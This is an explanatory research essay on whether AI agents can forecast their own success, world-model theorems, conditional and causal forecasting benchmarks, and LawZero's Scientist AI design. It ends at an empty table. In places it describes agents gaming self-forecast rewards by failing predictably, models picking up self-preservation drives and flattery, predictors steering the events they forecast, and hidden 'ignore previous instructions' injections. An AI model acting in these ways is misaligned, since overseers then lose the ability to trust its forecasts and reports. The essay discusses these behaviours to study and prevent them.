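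Another option is to leave the agent unchanged and train a separate program to forecast its success. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, using signals from the whole run, such as how the agent's confidence changes from step to step. This gives the agent no incentive to fail predictably, but it also teaches the agent nothing about its limits.

### A training gap or a lasting separation

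Agents seem to be poorly calibrated because their training has not targeted calibration. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had clearly improved in recent ones. Developers have mostly rewarded agents for finishing tasks, which gives agents little incentive to report that they will probably fail. Hathidara's results suggest that rewarding accurate self-forecasts during training can remove most of the overconfidence, even in a small model.

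It is less clear that training can fix discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on the more open-ended GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. Wiedmann and colleagues repeated each setup five times, and in 42% of setups the agent finished some runs but not others. If success partly depends on chance events later in a run, no forecast made at the start can fully separate successes from failures. But the coding agents were also poor at separating them when they reviewed their work afterward, when those events had already happened.

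In current agents, the ability to complete tasks can therefore improve without the ability to forecast success, or the reverse, as in ALFWorld. There is no good evidence that this separation is unavoidable. The coding agents are a weak example of high capability without foresight, since they failed at most of the tasks they were confident about. A stronger example would be an agent that completes most of a varied set of difficult tasks but still can't predict which ones it will fail, even after training on its own results.

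## What acting requires of prediction

Coding agents can repair some programs despite badly misjudging their chances of success, so agents evidently don't need every kind of forecast to be accurate to get things done. But acting must require some prediction, because an agent with no idea what its actions would do could succeed only by luck.

People usually summarise the good regulator theorem of 1970 as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same situation in the same way. This is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every situation. They prove the stronger result that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a *world model*,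 an internal model that gives the probability of the next state for each state and action.

### Goals, depth and failure

In the theorem, an agent sees the current state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with some fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*, *n*. For example, a maintenance robot might have to find an engineer and then alert them. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching someone who can.

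The *failure rate*, *d*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 10% achieves it at least 54% of the time. An agent with a low failure rate can therefore still fail often, if even the best possible agent would fail about as often. The theorem requires the agent to stay within this bound for every goal up to depth *n*.

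### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues show how to extract an agent's world model by giving it goals that force it to bet on an outcome. Suppose a button on a coffee machine produces coffee 70% of the time, and an experimenter tells a robot to press it ten times. If the robot raises its left arm first, it succeeds by getting at most *r* coffees. If it raises its right arm first, it succeeds by getting more than *r*. The robot can't change the odds, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome.

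| *r* | Chance of at most *r* coffees | Chance of more than *r* | Better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The experimenter tries every value of *r* and records the value at which the robot changes arms. A robot with a failure rate of 10% has to change at 7, so the experimenter estimates 7/10, or 70%. A robot with a failure rate of 40% could still raise its right arm at 7, because 38% is more than three fifths of 62%. It would then change at 8, and the experimenter would estimate 80%.

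More trials give a better estimate. If *P* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

Each press counts as two sub-goals (pressing the button and getting a particular result) and raising an arm counts as one, so a goal of depth *n* involves (*n* − 1)/2 presses. Apart from the factor of 1 − *d*, the bound is the standard error of a frequency measured over that many presses. With *P* at 50% and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 10.5 percentage points at depth 51 and 3.3 at depth 501. Even an agent with a failure rate of 90% must contain the probability to within 10 points if it keeps that rate at depth 501.

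Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their errors shrank at about the expected rate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Agents that need no model

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the machine has two buttons, and the left one produces coffee 70% of the time and the right one 40%. A robot that wants coffee from its next press should always press the left button. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 99% and 1%, so its choice shows only which button is better. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always chooses perfectly.

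For longer goals, the best choice depends on the actual probabilities. Suppose the robot can succeed either by getting one coffee from the right button or by getting two in a row from the left. If the left button works 70% of the time, the chance of two in a row is 49%, and the robot should choose the left. If it worked only 60% of the time, the chance would be 36%, and the robot should choose the right. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that goals with only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures, are enough to recover the whole model.

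### How far the theorem reaches

The original proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see all of them and get from any one to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Real environments rarely meet these conditions. A company can't return to its earlier state after bankruptcy, and a negotiator can't see what the other side is thinking.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions but adds new conditions. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided they fail less than half the time. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two arms achieves at least half of what is possible, yet an observer can learn nothing from its choices. The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see depends on defining goals by the true state, so the agent might achieve a goal without being able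 to tell. If goals instead concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent that observes nothing would need no model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the limit on failure at every goal with a more realistic limit on average failure. The guarantee is weaker, because an agent with a good average can still fail completely on goals that involve a few particular actions. If the average failure rate is 10%, the bound on the model's average error stays above 10 points, however deep the goals are.

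These results show that general agents need predictive knowledge, but only about the environment in which they pursue their goals. A coding agent may be able to predict how a program will respond to a change but not who will win an election. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that are irrelevant to its goals. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove that agents that follow instructions in ordinary language must contain a partial world model, which covers only the actions that matter for their tasks.

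The theorem's bound is also loose for rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the error bound at depth 501 and a failure rate of 10% is about 0.2 percentage points. That is twice the probability of the disaster, so an agent could treat the disaster as impossible and still satisfy the theorem.

An experimenter can work out the model from the agent's choices, but the agent may not be able to report it. An agent could choose well between two repairs and still estimate its chance of success poorly when asked. Good agents may therefore do badly in forecasting tests, even on subjects their own decisions depend on.

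The theorem proves that an agent that pursues goals contains predictions, but it does not imply that a system containing the same predictions must pursue goals. This is the most important point for anyone who wants to build a predictor without goals. A printed table of the coffee machine's probabilities is a perfect world model of the machine, yet the table has no goals. But, as Richens and colleagues point out, an accurate world model is enough to work out a good plan for any well-defined goal. Someone who has the table and wants coffee only needs to look up the better button.

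### Event, conditional and causal forecasts

Looking up the better button is easy because nothing except the button affects the coffee. In most real decisions, the same circumstances influence both what people do and what happens to them, so a planner must choose carefully which probability to use. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An event forecast is the probability of *Y*. A conditional forecast is the probability of *Y* given that someone observes *X*. A causal forecast is the probability of *Y* if someone makes *X* happen and leaves its other causes as they are, written *P*(*Y* given do(*X*)).

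Alexander illustrates the difference with an election. Voters may want to know whether electing the opposition would harm the economy. But a weak economy makes the opposition more likely to win, and may also continue after the election. Suppose the economy has a 50% chance of being weak on election day. The opposition wins 80% of the time if the economy is weak and 30% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, a recession follows 40% of the time after a weak economy and 10% of the time after a strong one.

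| Forecast | Chance of a recession |
|---|---|
| Event forecast | 25% |
| Conditional forecast, given that the opposition wins | 32% |
| Conditional forecast, given that the government wins | 17% |
| Causal forecast, if voters elect the opposition | 25% |
| Causal forecast, if voters elect the government | 25% |

All of these forecasts are correct. But a voter who relied on the conditional ones would conclude that electing the opposition nearly doubles the risk of recession, when the election result doesn't affect that risk.

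The remedy is to compare the parties under the same economic conditions. In a weak economy, the chance of a recession is 40% whoever wins, and in a strong economy it is 10%. Weighting these figures by the probability of each kind of economy gives 25% for both parties. The forecasting experts Alexander interviewed suggest that AI could do this with many more factors. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which would exhaust a human forecaster but take an AI system only some computing time. At least one company tries something similar, although nobody has published a study of how well it works.

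More computing time solves only part of the problem. The forecaster also has to include every important common cause, since omitting one can bring the error back, and has to leave out consequences of the action. If the new government's budget causes a recession, comparing only cases with the same budget would hide that harm.

The world models in the theorem avoid this difficulty because the agent sees the whole state, including every common cause. Given the state, the probabilities of what happens next are the same whether an action is chosen or observed. Nayebi shows that the model extracted from such an agent is therefore approximately causal if choosing an action in that environment is equivalent to intervening. Some causal questions still can't be answered with the model, such as whether a patient who died after one treatment would have survived with another.

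### Testing forecasts by replaying a world

According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. The experts expected this ability to improve gradually, and in November 2026 they thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters at it.

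Causal forecasts are harder to score because history happens only once. If voters elect the opposition, nobody can observe how the economy would have done if the government had stayed in power. The institute's solution is to use simulated worlds, which researchers can rerun from the same point. IARPA proposed the same idea in 2017, with forecasters reading reports of games of *Civilization* played by computer, in which rival societies build cities, develop technology and fight.

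Lee and colleagues described the method in June for Freeciv, a free version of the game. They save a game at turn 60 and give forecasters a written report of it. The researchers can then change one thing in the saved game, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury, and play on. Since the two versions differ only in that change, averaging over many replays would show its effect. They describe these first experiments as demonstrations rather than a full test.

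In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had tested 24 models more thoroughly by November. They replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times, which let them score a forecast against how often an event happened instead of against a single outcome. For the conditional questions, they asked each model for a forecast, revealed one fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again.

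When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, their new forecasts were no better than their old ones. The average squared error was 0.119, whereas using the true probability from before the fact came out would have scored 0.015. Most of the error therefore came from not knowing how the game usually develops, rather than from misunderstanding the fact. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the replays start from the complete saved game and the models saw only a report.

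Lee and colleagues tested causal forecasts in a disease simulator. The models read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and predicted new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of the population got a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine, and generally more capable models did better still. The models were least accurate at 25% coverage and most accurate at 90%, perhaps because an outbreak nearly stops when almost everyone has the vaccine. Even without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat textbook epidemic equations based on the same report.

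The vaccine questions show that models can use a stated cause, but they don't test the mistake in the election example. The researchers imposed the vaccine, so it shared no common cause with the outcome. A harder test would include two questions about one Freeciv game: how a civilization will do if it becomes a republic on its own, and how it will do if the researchers make it one. Rich civilizations may be more likely to become republics, in which case the answers should differ. Neither version of the benchmark reports this comparison.

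### Three routes from predictor to agent

There are at least three ways to turn a good predictor into an agent without retraining it, and each requires something different of the predictor.

| Route | What someone adds | What the predictor must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Searching over actions | A goal, a list of actions and software to compare them | Causal forecasts of what each action would lead to |
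| Copying an expert | A description of the situation and a way to carry out the answer | Forecasts of what a skilled person would do |
| Sampling text | Software that picks one word after another, and tools that carry out what it writes | The probability of each possible next word |

**Searching over actions.** Software can apply the usual rule of choice directly by estimating how likely each action is to achieve the goal, then choosing the action with the highest probability. This requires causal forecasts, because conditional ones can lead the software to choose a bad action. For example, patients on ventilators die more often than other patients because doctors use ventilators for the sickest people. Software that used conditional forecasts to search for a treatment could recommend that hospitals stop using ventilators.

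Search also needs many forecasts. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans to compare. Khetarpal and colleagues write that searching directly with a large pre-trained model is inefficient and inaccurate. In tabletop robotics tasks, they got better results from partial models that considered only the relevant actions. Others are building models to make such forecasts, such as the language world models of *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026).

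Comparing many plans also magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose 1,000 plans each have a 10% chance of success, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best-looking plan will appear to have about a 26% chance, though its true chance is still 10%. Searching thousands of plans may therefore require a more accurate predictor than judging a single one.

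These errors can be hard to discover. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that a forecast may affect which conditions come about, and so which forecasts anyone can check. If a predictor wrongly gives a good plan a 5% chance of success, nobody will try the plan or find the mistake.

**Copying an expert.** The software can instead ask what a skilled person would do in the situation, and then do it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, explains why the same predictor can often answer both kinds of question. The joint probability of an action and its result splits into two parts:

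*P*(action and result, given the situation) = *P*(action, given the situation) × *P*(result, given the situation and the action).

The probability of the action describes how people behave, and the probability of the result describes how the world responds. A system that has learned to predict full records of people at work has learned both. Search uses what the system has learned about results, while copying an expert needs only what it has learned about behaviour. Copying doesn't require an explanation of why the expert's action works, and nobody has to list the options or define the goal, because the expert has already done so. Qin and colleagues found that models which predict competent work well also tend to do it well, which suggests that copying experts is practical.

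Copying experts works less well in situations they rarely face. An expert may also rely on information the predictor lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. And a faithful copy of an expert will be only about as good as the expert.

One way to get a better plan from a predictor is to have it assume that the plan succeeded and then predict what it was. This can select for luck instead of skill. If someone became a millionaire overnight, they may well have bought a winning lottery ticket, but buying tickets is a bad plan. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines plans that people would get from a predictor and carry out themselves. It also warns that a plan can be unsafe even if it is an accurate prediction of what a human would write.

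**Sampling text.** A language model trained only to predict text gives a probability for each possible next word. Software can pick a word according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat. If the text so far looks like it was written by someone trying to win a contract or break into a computer, the continuation will probably pursue the same goal. Once the software can send emails and run commands, the text has the same effects as if a person had written it. The system can therefore act without forecasting the effects of its actions or being asked what to do.

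It also differs from the other routes because nobody has to choose the goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems trained to predict human text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation, in ways their developers neither intend nor control. A person who asks for help with a spreadsheet could get an answer shaped by motives common in the training text.

Sampling also creates confusion between conditional and causal forecasts. Suppose a model is continuing a doctor's notes, and the software samples the words "I checked the scan and found no fracture". If a real doctor had written this, it would be good evidence that the bone is intact. Here nobody has checked a scan, but the model will predict the rest of the notes as if someone had. To avoid this mistake, the model has to treat its own words as an action the software took, not as evidence about the patient. Bengio and colleagues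 require their predictor to treat its released answers this way. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) adds that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its answers.

A developer could make search harder by building a predictor that won't answer causal questions, but it would be much less useful to anyone with a decision to make. This restriction also wouldn't block the other two routes, which need only a system that predicts what people do and write. The hurricane model is safe from all three routes only because it has no information about people and its users can't change a storm's course.

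## Training a predictor that has no goals

The hurricane model is safe because its subject is narrow. A predictor that can answer questions about medicines, elections and wars has to learn how people behave, mostly from text that people wrote while pursuing their own goals. LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed plan for training such a system without giving it goals. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Bengio and colleagues published the current design in June 2026 and revised it in July.

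In this design, software first rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. A neural network called the Predictor then learns to give the probability that a statement is true. A second model, the Explainer, generates considerations for the Predictor to use. Finally, ordinary code determines whether to release the answer. For example, suppose a drug company announces that its new pill prevents migraines, and some doctors doubt it.

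### Separating claims from facts

An ordinary language model learns to continue text, so if its training text often says that the pill works, the model becomes more likely to write that too. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. Each additional page makes a model trained on that internet more likely to repeat the claim and makes the error harder to correct later.

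LawZero's remedy is *contextualization*, which turns the training data into two kinds of record. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A *communication act* records what a particular source said, where, and when. The company's announcement becomes "On 3 March, the company stated in a press release that its pill prevents migraines", which is true even if the pill is useless. Another flat-Earth page becomes evidence about the people who write such pages.

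The system records most text, including tweets and the claims in scientific papers, as communication acts. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be a true record. If a web page contains a hidden instruction such as "ignore previous instructions", the system records only that somebody wrote those words. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, this should weaken many of the tricks people use to manipulate chatbots.

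The boundary between factual records and communication acts is still unclear. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a factual record, but they treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. Somebody has to decide which findings are well enough established to enter as facts, and mistakes could do lasting damage because training treats those records as true. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm for it. They recommend data quality checks and more cautious answers to protect against errors.

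### Learning which claims are true

The Predictor is trained to match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability you get by updating a starting probability, the *prior*, on all the data. The prior covers possible causal models of the world, which are programs that describe how some things affect others, and gives shorter programs higher probability.

A small calculation shows how this works for the pill. Suppose the prior chance that it works is 25%, and the company would make its announcement 90% of the time if the pill worked and 30% of the time if it didn't. After the announcement, the probability is

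0.25 × 0.9 / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3) = 0.50.

If a thousand websites copy the announcement without checking it, the probability stays at 50%, because they would have copied it whether or not the pill worked. But an independent trial whose measurements are 80% likely with a working pill and 20% likely with a useless one raises the probability to 80%.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for the whole world, so the Predictor has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training *loss* (a measure of error) that is zero only when every answer matches the posterior, but they don't give a formula for it. Training starts from a random network instead of an existing language model, because a random network is very unlikely to have coherent goals.

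The data may never directly show whether the pill works. The Predictor has to infer this as a *latent variable*, something unobserved that helps explain the observations. The Explainer proposes these variables. When a record contains a claim, one explanation the Explainer must include is that the claim is true. It could also propose that the company wanted to raise its share price.

The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts it according to how well the explanation accounts for the records. "The pill works" could explain the trial results, patients' diaries and repeat prescriptions together, while the share price explains only the announcement. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect explanations based on facts to dominate, though they list this as an assumption that needs testing.

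The Explainer also helps to answer questions after training. Suppose it asks whether the trial kept patients and doctors from knowing who got the pill. The Predictor gives this a 60% chance, and says that the pill works with 90% probability if it is true and 65% if it is not. The answer is then

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80.

A user can inspect each step. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer to be neutral, because the Predictor evaluates whatever it suggests. If the probabilities were exact, bias in the Explainer would be harmless, since averaging over any consideration, even an irrelevant one, gives the same answer. With approximate probabilities, a biased choice of considerations could distort the result.

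### Deciding whether to release an answer

Before releasing the 80% figure, the surrounding code runs a check called the Guardrail. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The code then compares the *log-odds*, which are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead.

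For the pill, the harm might be serious injury to patients who give up a treatment they need. If the answer raises the chance of such injury from 1.0% to 1.1%, the log-odds rise by about 0.10, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would release the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work, and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and the system would refuse.

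The complete system therefore has the goal of avoiding the specified harm, but people wrote that goal and can inspect it. They also have to choose which harms count. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, says this should be a social choice, preferably a democratic one. The check also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe option, which could be wrong if a doctor urgently needs one.

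### Training without feedback from the world

The design's central rule, *consequence invariance*, is that the effects of the model's outputs on the world must never influence how training updates the model. A method that rewards outputs for their effects favours models that are good at producing those effects. For example, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes chatbots' flattery to training on human approval, because people often rate a pleasing answer above a true one.

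| Training method | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding answers that people approve of | No | Approval is an effect of the answer |
| Rewarding an agent for completing tasks | No | Success is an effect of its actions |
| Keeping the version that forecasts best after release | No | Its forecasts may have influenced events |
| Rewarding answers that are expected to reduce future errors | No | Expected effects count as well as actual ones |
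| Scoring answers against a fixed set of past records | Yes | The answers can't change those records |
| Adding later events to the data for a new Predictor | Yes | They enter as ordinary records |

The rule would exclude Hathidara's training of agents to forecast their own success in household tasks. Those agents could improve their forecasting rewards by failing predictably, because their actions determined the outcome. The rule would not exclude training on old election results, which the model could not have influenced.

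The last permitted method still allows indirect feedback. If a company trained a series of Predictors and kept developing whichever line pleased its customers most, the effects of the Predictors' answers would influence which lines it continued. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection within a training run, but developers would also have to avoid it between runs.

The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. During training, it would get questions such as "If you answered 70%, how likely would the event be?" Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that answering these hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem. The Guardrail depends on accurate answers because it has to compare a world in which the system answers with one in which it doesn't.

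Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance as a mathematical symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior and nothing in the past distinguishes them, swapping them must not change how training proceeds. They use a counter to illustrate this symmetry in a trained Predictor. The counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of moving right equals the Predictor's forecast, within limits, so a Predictor could steer the counter to +5 by forecasting "right" below 5 and "left" above it. A Predictor with the symmetry must treat mirror images alike, so if it forecasts a 60% chance of "right" at +3, it must forecast a 60% chance of "left" at −3. It therefore can't pull the counter towards +5 from both places.

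But the same Predictor could steer the counter towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has, and many real outcomes have no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also say that the mathematical requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour. An auditor would probably have to examine the training code.

### From the 2025 proposal to a safety theorem

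*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes an earlier version of the plan, without equations. That version combined a world model that generates theories with a second component that uses them to answer questions. The paper argues that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power would make the system safer and more accurate by bringing it closer to that solution. To avoid influencing events, the system could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. In the 2026 design, each released answer is instead an action whose effects the Predictor has to forecast.

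Real training always stops before it reaches the best solution, so it isn't enough for that solution to be safe. The main addition in 2026 is a theorem about the imperfect Predictors that training produces. In the theorem, a Predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, compared with never answering, by more than an acceptable amount.

The theorem groups all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

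chance of getting a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

After training, the dangerous share in each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average across bands is also at most *C* × *R*. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion instead, the bound is 100%, which is useless. The safety case depends on reasons to believe both numbers are small.

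Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor that acts as the Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make each error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all of them is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They argue that *C* is also small because, under consequence invariance, training does not directly favour Predictors that make these errors.

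Bengio and colleagues describe the chatbot figure as illustrative, and their theorem does not require independent errors. But the figure could be very different without independence, because neural networks learn general patterns and one misunderstanding could cause all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in 1,000 failed to recognise slow manipulation as harmful, *R* would be at least 0.001 however many users the chatbot had. Such a Predictor would be dangerous by the theorem's definition even though it had no goals. They accept that the rarity argument can fail if many Predictors with similar loss share the errors that cause harm. They require training to include enough questions about safety for these errors to affect the loss.

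Four assumptions carry most of the argument.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | A common blind spot could make the bound useless |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | Predictors that were rare at the start could be common at the end |
| The ideal posterior would be safe behind the Guardrail | Even perfect training could produce a harmful system |
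| Nobody chose the prior or data to cause harm | Honest answers could lead people towards a harmful outcome |

The third assumption is stronger than it may seem, because the Guardrail checks one answer at a time. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, every answer would pass a threshold of 0.5, but the total rise would be 10 if the effects added up. The ideal posterior can also miss dangers that the data don't reveal. If no record suggests that a chemical is poisonous, an honest Predictor may approve its use.

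The theorem covers only dangers that arise within the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse of accurate answers, and agents that use the Predictor. They leave groups of interacting Predictors to future work. LawZero's announcement describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

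### Whether rarity survives training

Bengio explains the rarity argument with the board game Go. If only 1% of possible moves are good at each turn, a player who chooses at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of making 100 good moves in a row. Yet AI systems that began as random networks have learned to beat the best human players. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is meant to find one. The rarity of a kind of network before training is therefore weak evidence that it will be rare after training.

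The Go systems, however, got a reward for winning. Bengio and colleagues argue that training can reliably find such a rare target only if a signal shows when it is getting closer, and their method provides no such signal for harm. The theorem also compares Predictors with the same loss, so an improvement in accuracy does not by itself increase *C*. The remaining danger is an accidental correlation between being dangerous and something that training favours. Bengio and colleagues expect the resulting increase in *C* to depend on the complexity of the harm rather than on the far larger number of questions a Predictor can answer.

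Such a correlation could plausibly arise because a capable Predictor has to represent how fraudsters plan in order to predict their behavior. In a trained network, a fault that lets this representation influence the network's own answers might be enough to produce thousands of coordinated errors, which would take an extraordinary coincidence in a random network. Bengio and colleagues respond that a hidden planner would either show up in the Explainer's reasoning or cause errors that increase the loss, but they concede that a network could contain representations it can't express in words.

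Measuring *R* and *C* would answer the question, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither is directly computable. No random network will be as accurate as a fully trained one, so researchers can't study the most important bands by random sampling. They could instead train many networks and search for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

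A simpler result avoids *C*. If the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail, and the Predictor comes close enough to the posterior, then the Predictor is safe too. This result is easier to believe, but it applies only in the limit of unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how close the Predictor has to come.

### Whether human aims come with human text

Contextualization is also meant to keep the Predictor from acquiring human drives, as language models may when they learn to imitate text. The Predictor is told that the company praised its pill and has to explain why, but it never has to write as the company. LawZero cites an Anthropic finding that training on text which mentions bad behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way. If the Predictor has no tendency to continue text, it should be less vulnerable to this.

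Bengio and colleagues say that a good Predictor could still imitate an ordinary language model, reproducing its next-word probabilities if someone asked how likely each continuation was. Software could then sample text from those probabilities and act on the result. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts, not about the behaviour of agents. Taken literally, this would rule out questions about how people will vote or whether a government will go to war, and answering such questions is among the main reasons to want a general forecaster.

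A less obvious problem is that the Predictor could learn the wrong meaning for a statement, such as treating "the pill works" as "experts would say that the pill works". Outside mathematics and science, few records are certain enough to count as facts, so the problem is most likely there. When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named this one. He and his colleagues propose testing whether the Predictor's answers stay the same when the wording or language changes, and whether they contradict each other. But a Predictor that consistently reported expert opinion could pass these tests. A better test would use questions that experts confidently got wrong, as later measurements showed, with those measurements left out of the training data.

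This is part of a wider problem that AI safety researchers call *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model's answers to reflect its internal knowledge. Bengio claims only a partial solution. The Predictor may answer "unknown" when it could have inferred the truth, but more training should make it very rare for the Predictor to be confidently wrong about what the data imply. For example, it should almost never assign a probability above 95% to a statement whose posterior probability is below 90%. That would suit a Guardrail, which can refuse whenever the Predictor's answer is uncertain.

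The method also works for uncertain events. Even when it is neither certain nor impossible that a plan will cause harm, the statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is either true or false, so the Predictor can learn to judge it. However, the guarantee applies only to typical questions. Unusual ones can still get overconfident answers, and an agent that tried thousands of plans might find one that the Guardrail wrongly approved.

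### Whether a predictor has to choose what to read

All eight models did better on FABENCH with search, so a Predictor limited to its training data would probably fall behind other AI forecasters. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that their system will remain ignorant of some things. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them. According to the 2025 proposal, scientists could still use the system's probabilities to choose good experiments.

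Bengio and colleagues allow the surrounding code to search the web, query databases and run programs. New documents must go through contextualization before the Predictor uses them. A learned component may choose the searches, but its training must reward it for reducing the Predictor's loss, not for effects on the world. This setup seems workable for most forecasting questions, which require a lot of reading but no intervention in events.

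This approach also moves some of the agency into the surrounding code. A program that plans a long investigation makes many choices, and the theorem doesn't cover them. A limited search tool with a fixed set of sources would be easier to audit, but might find less. Metaculus' simple bots, which receive a news summary and choose nothing themselves, were competitive until 2025 and then fell behind, which suggests that restricting search this way could come to limit accuracy.

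### No trained Predictor yet

LawZero appears not to have published a trained Predictor, or any figure for its accuracy, by early December 2026. Its research page showed neither in November, but the page also omitted the June paper and may have been out of date. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

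Nobody can therefore say how the Scientist AI would score on ForecastBench, or how much accuracy it would lose without reinforcement learning. The theoretical case for its accuracy applies only with enough data and computing power, and includes no estimate of how much is enough. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed. Both are large changes, and the 2026 paper provides neither a formula for the objective nor an algorithm for processing the data.

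As a cheaper experiment, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on contextualized data with the new objective. This model would not have the random starting point that the safety argument relies on, but researchers could use it to test the other ideas. On questions where popular or expert opinion turned out to be wrong, they could compare it with a copy trained on the same text in its original form. If the contextualized version did no better, LawZero would know before paying to train a large Predictor from scratch.

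## Checking whether a predictor steers what it predicts

LawZero designed its training to produce a predictor that never chooses an answer for its effects. Users would still want to check this, because people act on forecasts. A system that anticipated their reactions could improve its score by giving whichever forecasts made events easiest to predict. Its track record might not reveal the problem, since many of its forecasts would come true.

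### How a reward for accuracy becomes a preference

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Reading the forecast changes what depositors do. The table gives the chance of a run after each of several possible forecasts. For forecasts up to 20%, the chance is halfway between the forecast and 10%.

| Newspaper announces | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
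|---|---|---|
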